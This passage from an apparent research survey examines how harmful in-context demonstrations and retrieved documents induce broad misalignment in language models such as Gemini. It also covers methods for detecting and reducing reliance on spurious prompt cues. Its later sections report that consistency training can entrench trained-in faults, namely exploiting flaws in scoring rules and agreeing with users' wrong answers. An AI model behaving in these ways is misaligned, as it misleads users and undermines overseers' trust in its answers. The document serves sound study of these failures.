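GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned responses. The test had only 32 responses per condition, so a model with a true misalignment rate of 5% would still give none about 19% of the time (0.95³²). Several open-weight Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent difference between demonstrations and documents, even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

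Even Gemini's rate of misaligned responses varied widely with the material. Bad medical advice produced only 4.7%. Financial advice produced about 40% with two, four or eight examples but 9.4% with 32, as refusals became more common. The researchers used a single set of examples for this comparison, so they can't tell whether the number of examples, their content or the length of the prompt caused the fall.

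Retrieved documents had a narrower effect. Liu and colleagues built a collection of documents, half harmful and half sensible. They had a search program choose eight for each question and told Gemini to follow the behaviour in them. On questions about the same subject as the documents, 18.8% of responses were unsafe for finance and 54.5% for sports. On the broader questions, the financial documents led to misalignment in 4.5% of coherent responses, which was not significantly more than without the instruction. The sports documents led to misalignment in 11 of 22 coherent responses.

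The subject with more unsafe answers on its own questions thus also had more on other questions. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found a regular relationship of this kind in fine-tuning. The rate of a behaviour within the training subject predicted the rate outside it, in much the same way for Qwen and Llama models. Two subjects are far too few to show that the same holds for prompts.

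### A character, a format or a request

One explanation is that the model infers a character from its training examples. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that language models learn to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer. Someone who hides flaws in code is more likely to be malicious than a random programmer, so training on such code makes the Assistant more malicious in general. They add that this broad effect disappears if the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, because writing it is then no longer a sign of malice.

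This account explains why the effect is broad. Eight answers about money don't show a model what to write to a lonely person, but if the model infers a reckless character from them, that character would give reckless advice there too. The account also explains why labelling the answers as negative examples makes them harmless, since they are then no longer evidence of what the speaker is like. It also fits a result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), where fine-tuning on subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than fine-tuning on obviously wrong ones. Subtle errors arguably look more like deceit than obvious errors do, since obvious ones look more like jokes.

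In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Llama-3.1-8B's answers changed slowly at first, then sharply, and then levelled off as it saw more demonstrations of psychopathic and other personalities. One would expect this pattern if each demonstration added to the evidence for a character. But the test questions were the same kind as the demonstrations, so the experiment didn't measure effects on unrelated subjects. Gemini's 40% after only two examples also doesn't look much like a slow build-up.

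The results from conversation histories are harder for the character account to explain. An assistant's own earlier replies should be the most direct evidence of its character, yet they had almost no effect without the instruction to continue. The account could still be right if training gives the usual Assistant such a high prior that eight bad replies barely change it, while written-out demonstrations introduce a different speaker. The experiments don't rule this out.

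Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the character explanation for fine-tuned models. They found that fine-tuned models gave their most harmful answers to prompts that the original model had represented as similar to the training data. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. When they instead gave the original models eight demonstrations of evil answers, harm did not tend to decrease as prompts became less similar to the training data. They concluded from this contrast that fine-tuning does something other than install a general evil character.

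The comparison is less informative than it seems. The distances were apparently measured from the insecure code used in fine-tuning. The demonstrations didn't contain that code, so there was no reason to expect their effect to vary with those distances. The demonstrations were also openly evil answers to varied questions, which makes them a poor test of generalisation from one narrow field.

A second possibility is that the model simply continues a format, as it continues a repeated phrase. The controls are strong evidence against the simplest version of this idea, since the repeated questions and answers had no effect under a different label, and a real conversation, which also has a repeated layout, had very little effect. Format may still cue the model to produce a particular behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation,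 and the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to fill in a template and answer as a piece of Python code, as in the insecure examples, the rate rose to 22.3%.

An implied request best explains the control results. Examples that end in an unfinished response imply that the user wants more of the same, and labels such as "negative examples" remove that implication. Stating the request explicitly restored the effect even for documents. A competing instruction can also cancel the effect. In each of four tests, misaligned responses from Gemini fell from between 40 and 56% to 0 out of 105 when a system message, which takes priority over the user's message, included an instruction to treat the harmful text as evidence.

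A model could both obey a request and infer a character, though. The apparent request may determine whether it continues the examples, while the character it infers from them may determine how it answers a question about loneliness. When given a description of a reckless or harmful persona and no examples, Gemini gave misaligned responses 68.8% of the time for finance and 42.2% for sports, more often than it did with demonstrations in the same experiment. So a character is enough to produce the broad behaviour, but this doesn't show that the model infers one from demonstrations.

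Liu and colleagues looked for the mechanism inside gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They found a direction in its hidden states that distinguished prompts combining harmful answers with an instruction to continue. Pushing the hidden states along or against that direction did not change the rate of misaligned responses more reliably than pushing them in random directions. They therefore claim to have found the conditions under which the effect occurs, but not its internal cause.

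## Trials of methods for detecting and reducing the errors

In the experiments with harmful examples, a single label or instruction could cause or prevent the error. People who rely on a prompt need to find out which of its features have such an effect before they can choose a remedy. They can then change the prompt, correct the model's output probabilities, remove some of the model's components or retrain it.

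### A procedure for detection

The tests in earlier sections combine into one procedure:

1. Write down the intended rule, then list every other feature shared by the demonstrations that have the same label.
2. For each feature, write test inputs on which it and the intended rule give different answers, with equal numbers for each label.
3. Run these inputs with the original prompt, then with the demonstrations in another order and another format.
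4. Run them again without the demonstrations.
5. Compare the errors.

The survey by Song and colleagues can serve as a checklist for the first step, since it covers words, concepts, overlap between passages, position and style. Concepts are easy to miss because no single word has to recur. If every demonstration about a city is negative and every one about a country is positive, a model may label a cheerful sentence about another city as negative.

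The following invented prompt sorts messages to a help desk.

| Message | Label |
|---|---|
| "Our shop is down and we can't take orders!" | urgent |
| "Every card payment is failing!" | urgent |
| "Could you change the logo on my invoice?" | routine |
| "When is your next training session?" | routine |

The urgent messages come first and are statements ending with exclamation marks, while the routine ones end with question marks. A tester can separate urgency from punctuation by using urgent questions ("Why has nobody been able to log in since this morning?") and routine exclamations ("I love the new colour scheme!"). Suppose the tester writes 20 of each and gets these results.

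| Version of the prompt | Urgent questions correct | Routine exclamations correct | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 18 | 14 |
| Urgent demonstrations moved to the end | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Instruction only, no demonstrations | 17 | 19 | 4 |

Ten of the 14 errors disappear without the demonstrations, so the demonstrations probably caused those ten. Changing the order of the demonstrations leaves the total the same but changes where the errors fall. With the routine examples last, the model answers "routine" more often, which adds errors on urgent questions and prevents some on exclamations. A tester who had written only exclamations would have seen 18 correct answers out of 20 and missed most of the errors.

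The results don't show whether the model followed the punctuation or the form of the sentence, because both would lead to the same output on every test input. A message such as "Could you resend my invoice!" would distinguish between them.

### Automating the search

This procedure finds only the shortcuts that the tester has listed. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the listing for text classifiers, which are models trained to assign one of a few labels. Their system works in four stages:

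1. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. A program keeps the patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A language model edits texts to remove a pattern but keep the meaning, and the program measures how the classifier's predictions change.
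4. For the patterns that affect predictions, the program builds balanced groups of examples and uses them to retrain the classifier.

The second stage measures association with an odds ratio. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for the label "contradiction". If a third of the pairs without "never" were contradictions (odds of 0.5), the odds for pairs with it would be 0.5 × 2.86 = 1.43, a probability of about 59%.

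An association in the data doesn't show that a classifier uses the word. The third stage tests this by comparing a text *x* with its edited version *x*′:

Δ*p* = *p*(label | *x*′) − *p*(label | *x*).

A pattern counts as a shortcut only if removing it causes a statistically significant fall in the probability of the associated label, and the fall exceeds a set minimum. Of the ten patterns that reached this stage for MNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a similar model with more thorough pre-training, used six. Neither model relied on the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio was 10.01.

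None of the 13 patterns that the system could test on film reviews passed the third stage. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct, because a sentiment classifier should use words of praise and blame. But they had not planted a shortcut in the reviews, so this result can't show that the system would have found one.

Retraining with balanced groups raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, a test in which overlapping words are misleading, by up to 12.6 percentage points, to 65.0%. Accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs changed by no more than 1.2 points. In a task on toxic comments, retraining with groups based on UNMASK's patterns raised accuracy on the worst-handled group from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as with hand-labelled groups (70.1%). A simpler search based on single words reached 68.2% with the same retraining method. With a different method, single words did better than UNMASK's patterns,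 at 69.3% against 66.0%.

The system would need changes to work on prompts, because its second stage requires far more examples than a prompt usually contains. If two of the four help-desk messages shared a feature by chance, it would separate the labels perfectly one time in three. A tester could skip this stage and have the language model propose patterns, then edit test inputs to see whether the answers change.

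Ravuru and Srivastava say that their code-based patterns can't capture topic or style, so the system might miss the shortcut in the film and restaurant prompt. An edit can also change more than the intended pattern, although 94 of the 100 edits they checked kept the correct label.

### Changing the examples or stating the rule

The most direct remedy is to add demonstrations that break the pattern. *Counterbalancing* does this by making each irrelevant feature appear equally often with every label. In the help-desk prompt, this would require an urgent exclamation, an urgent question, a routine exclamation and a routine question.

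A writer needs 2ᵏ⁺¹ demonstrations to cover every combination of *k* yes-or-no features with both labels, which is 4 for one feature, 16 for three and 64 for five. Fewer demonstrations are enough to balance each feature separately, but a combination of features may then still fit all the labels.

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on changing the examples. On the betting task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, GPT-3.5 chose the misleading answer 34 percentage points more often when the outcomes in the examples matched the correct answers than when they didn't.

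This comparison may exaggerate the benefit. If every replacement demonstration had an outcome that contradicted the correct answer, the model could have learned to answer "no" whenever the person won, which is another shortcut but gives the correct answer on the test. A counterbalanced prompt would include both kinds of bet, but even then the model may not follow the intended rule reliably. In experiments by Si and colleagues, eight disambiguating examples out of 16 left the instruction-tuned GPT-3 close to an even split between the two rules.

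Stating the rule takes only a sentence, but in those experiments it helped only the instruction-tuned model. Warning a model about a misleading cue isn't always enough either. In one of Chua and colleagues' tests, the prompt contained an argument for a wrong option, and the user said they did not know whether the argument was correct. GPT-3.5 still chose that option 67 points more often than without the argument. Adding an irrelevant fact about an option's first letter increased selection of that option by 14 points, even though the prompt warned that the fact might be irrelevant. The models might have done worse without these warnings, but the figures don't include that comparison.

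Better demonstrations also can't remove errors that enter the prompt later, such as the model's own wrong answers. Dropping older turns with a sliding window can remove some of these errors, but it also removes any useful information in those turns.

### Correcting the probabilities

*Contextual calibration* leaves the prompt unchanged and corrects the model's preference for certain labels. Zhao and colleagues proposed it in *Calibrate Before Use*. The tester replaces the test input with a content-free one, such as "N/A", and records the probability *c* that the model gives to each label. Since "N/A" is neither positive nor negative, any difference between these probabilities should reflect bias from the prompt or from training. The corrected probability of label *i* for a real input is

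*q*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ / *c*ᵢ) / Σⱼ (*p*ⱼ / *c*ⱼ),

where *p* is the original probability. Suppose the model gives "positive" 0.7 and "negative" 0.3 for "N/A", then 0.6 and 0.4 for a real review:

- positive: 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857
- negative: 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.333

Dividing each result by their sum, 2.190, gives about 0.39 for "positive" and 0.61 for "negative", so the answer changes to "negative". This happens because the model's original 0.6 for "positive" was lower than the 0.7 it gave to an input with no content.

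The table shows how accurately the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 sorted news stories by topic and questions by the type of answer they require.

| Demonstrations | News, before | News, after | Questions, before | Questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.9% | 73.9% | 47.4% | 57.4% |
| 1 | 62.1% | 77.1% | 57.7% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 61.0% | 85.9% | 60.2% | 69.7% |
| 8 | 79.1% | 84.3% | 45.6% | 66.9% |

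Calibration usually also made the choice of demonstrations matter less. With four demonstrations, the standard deviation across different sets fell from 10.9 to 1.3 percentage points on news stories. But with eight demonstrations on the question task, it rose from 4.0 to 6.5.

The method requires one extra query for each prompt and access to the label probabilities. It corrects a bias towards a label, but not reliance on a spurious feature. In the worked example, it divides the odds of "positive" by 7/3 for every review, so the model chooses that label only if its original probability was above 0.7. A model that classifies by topic might assign both labels equal probability when the input is "N/A", and calibration would then change none of its answers.

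The content-free input can itself introduce bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which a model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When both are "N/A", the model tends to predict "entailment", apparently because the two texts are identical. Calibration would then penalise that label on real inputs. Replacing "N/A" with random words did not remove the bias on this task.

Batch calibration estimates the bias from the model's average predictions on a batch of real, unlabelled inputs instead of artificial ones, as Sadrieh (2026) explains in the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. It needs enough inputs to form a batch, and an unrepresentative batch could distort the estimate. Suppose 80% of the reviews are positive and the model's average probabilities are correctly 0.8 for "positive" and 0.2 for "negative". If those averages replaced *c* in the formula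 above, a probability of 0.7 for "positive" would drop to 0.37, which could make a correct answer wrong.

### Averaging over prompts

Another approach is to ask the same question with several prompts and combine the noisy answers. Sadrieh describes one such method, Ask Me Anything, which rewrites each input as several questions. It can outperform a single carefully tuned prompt, but each additional prompt requires another run of the model.

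Combining answers works well when different prompts lead to different mistakes. If five prompts each give the correct answer 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is correct about 84% of the time. But a shortcut can affect all five prompts in the same way. If each prompt gives the intended answer only 30% of the time on inputs where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, a majority vote would give it only about 16% of the time, so combining answers across formats would make the model follow the wrong rule more consistently.

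### Removing components

Developers with access to a model's weights could try to *prune* (permanently remove) the components that copy misleading labels. The experiment by Halawi and colleagues suggests this would help only partly, because most of the damage from false labels remained after they switched off five such attention heads in GPT-J.

A developer would also need to check that the pruned model can still learn an unfamiliar labelling from its prompt, and test which rule it follows when the labels in a prompt fit two rules.

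### Training a model to ignore a cue

Training can also change how a model uses its prompt, as it did for the small in-context learners trained on many tasks with spurious features. *Symbol tuning* fine-tunes a model on prompts whose labels are arbitrary symbols, so the model has to learn the task from the demonstrations. This addresses reliance on the usual meanings of labels, but it can't resolve an underspecified prompt. If a symbol accompanies every positive film review, it could stand for either the topic or the sentiment. Replacing "positive" with such a symbol may remove the only clue that the writer meant sentiment.

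Chua and colleagues used *bias-augmented consistency training*, which aims to make a model answer in the same way with and without a misleading cue:

1. Ask the model a question without the cue and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue that points to a randomly chosen option, such as a user suggesting that B is correct.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the saved response to the question with the cue.

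The method needs no correct answers, since the model generates its own training targets. The cue points to a randomly chosen option, because a cue that always pointed to a wrong option would teach the model to avoid whatever the user suggested.

The researchers trained GPT-3.5 with only one kind of cue, the user's suggestion, then tested it with eight others on new tasks. They also trained a control model on its own responses to questions without cues. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose a particular wrong option when a cue pointed to it. Two rows instead show how often the model changed its answer when the user asked "Are you sure?" or when two responses swapped places.

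| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrong answer already given in the model's turn | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| A demonstration with a wrong label for the same question | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| An argument for the wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| A black square beside the correct answers in the demonstrations | 52 | 34 | 21 |
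| Misleading bets | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of two responses | 51 | 48 | 49 |

The average for the eight held-out cues fell from 43 to 27 points, a reduction of 37%. The control model averaged 38, so the reduction due to the cues in training was a little under 30%. The control model also showed more than half of the improvement for the black square, a cue that closely resembles the triggers that Tang, Kong and colleagues planted in demonstrations. When training used one wording of the suggestion instead of many paraphrases, the average reduction on held-out cues was only 20%.

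Consistency training also reduced errors that are hard to spot by reading. On exam questions, the share of GPT-3.5's responses that gave coherent reasoning for the misleading answer fell from 27.2% to 15.1%.

Accuracy on ordinary questions without demonstrations fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control model had a similar fall. Accuracy fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that instructed the model to repeat a user's mistakes. A model trained to ignore a user's suggestions may therefore also ignore some legitimate instructions.

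The training did not make answers more consistent across paraphrases of a question. It also had almost no effect on sensitivity to the order of two responses. Chua and colleagues point out that the method needs a version of the prompt without the cue, which can't exist for response order because two responses always have some order.

### Training on many phrasings

Reducing a model's sensitivity to phrasing may require training data made for that purpose. *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (Meng, Cao and Pottinger, 2025) studied models that label table columns. An existing system labelled a column containing "on-schedule" as "Status Type" when given one prompt and as "Date" when given another with the same meaning.

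The researchers fine-tuned models on several prompt templates for each column, updating only a small set of added weights to save computation. They report that performance was stable across templates and better than with single-template training. With a third of the original data, the method performed about as well as single-template training on all of it. They tested it on two collections of web tables, so the results don't show whether the stability carries over to unrelated tasks.

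Sadrieh's thesis tests such transfer. It trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets covering other tasks. To measure how much one question's result depends on phrasing, it uses the variance

*v* = (1/*k*) Σ (*s*ₗ − *s̄*)²,

where *k* is the number of phrasings, *s*ₗ is the score with phrasing *l*, and *s̄* is the question's average score. A question that the model gets right with three of four phrasings has a variance of 0.1875. If the model is always right or always wrong, the variance is zero.

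Average accuracy can hide this variation, as in the earlier example of the ten reviews. In Sadrieh's tests, on average, 54% of the variation on individual questions was not due to some phrasings being better than others overall. Choosing the best phrasing for a dataset would therefore leave much of the sensitivity to phrasing.

The thesis traces part of the problem to training. Each phrasing of an example produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every weight. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, at least two phrasings gave changes in opposite directions for 57% of the weights. If three phrasings give changes of +3, +2 and −1 for one weight, ordinary training averages them to 1.33. Prompt-TIES first discards the smallest fifth of each phrasing's changes. It then finds the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction, which gives 2.5 in this example.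 Prompt-DARE instead discards changes at random, scales up the rest and chooses a direction in the same way.

Sadrieh reports that these methods nearly halved the variance for individual questions in the two smallest models, the only ones that were fully fine-tuned, with little loss of accuracy. Simply training on more phrasings gave the highest accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variance. The new methods also need more memory because they keep a separate gradient for each phrasing, and the datasets had between 4 and 15 phrasings.

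The main score measures how much of the reference answer's text appears in the same order in the response. A correct answer in different words can therefore score badly. Hua and colleagues found the same problem in other studies of prompt sensitivity. Sadrieh argues that generating text is closer to how people use models than choosing between fixed options, but a judge that recognised equivalent answers could have credited reworded answers while still letting the models generate text.

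The variance also can't detect a shortcut that the model follows with every phrasing. The model then gets disambiguating questions wrong every time, so the variance on them is zero. Sadrieh's main robustness measure excludes questions that a model never gets right. This prevents consistent failure from counting as robustness, but it also leaves out the errors from such shortcuts.

### When consistency preserves a fault

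Consistency training relies on the model's answers without the cue being worth copying. To test what happens when they aren't, Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained faults into models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then applied seven kinds of consistency training.

Two of the methods used pairs of prompts with and without a cue. Chua and colleagues' method matches the model's written answers, and the other matches its internal activations. The table shows the change in how often the fault appeared, in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs.

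| Fault trained into the model | Matching activations | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in a test or scoring rule | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Harmful answers to unrelated questions | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Judging restaurant reviews by the word "ambiance" | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | +18.8 | +10.0 |

In the restaurant reviews, the spurious feature was a mention of ambiance. Training reviews that mentioned it were positive and the others were negative, and the test reviews reversed this pattern. Matching activations reduced the models' use of this shortcut in 6 of 20 runs, and matching answers reduced it in 14 of 20. If each run were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time, so neither result is clear evidence of an effect. The other five methods, which train a model on answers that it has selected, revised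 or scored, reduced use of the shortcut in about half of 173 runs. The models learned the shortcut in training, so these results may not apply to shortcuts that a model picks up from a prompt.

The fault that grew most also came from underspecified examples. Africa and Mani trained models on about 20 greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user's answer was always correct and the model confirmed it. These examples fit two rules, "check the answer" and "agree with the user". The models then often agreed when a user gave a wrong answer, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, which is 6. Consistency training strengthened this habit because its training targets were the models' own answers, which often already agreed with users' mistakes.

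Instruction training seems to offer some protection. Consistency training increased agreement with wrong answers by an average of 19.8 points in the base Llama 3.1 models but hardly changed it in the instruction-tuned ones. This may help explain why Chua and colleagues saw the opposite effect in GPT-3.5, which was instruction-tuned and did not start with a planted fault.

The cause of the increase is less certain. Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common if faulty answers tend to score higher. But in most of their measurements, the scores had little relation to the fault. Training on a single unselected answer to each question did not increase agreement with wrong answers, which suggests that selecting or revising answers contributed in some other way.

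They recommend testing a model after consistency training as well as before. For shortcuts in prompts, the testing should include a disambiguating test. If a model follows sentiment with one separator and topic with another, consistency training could spread either rule, depending on which answers the model learns to copy. Ordinary reviews wouldn't reveal which rule had spread.
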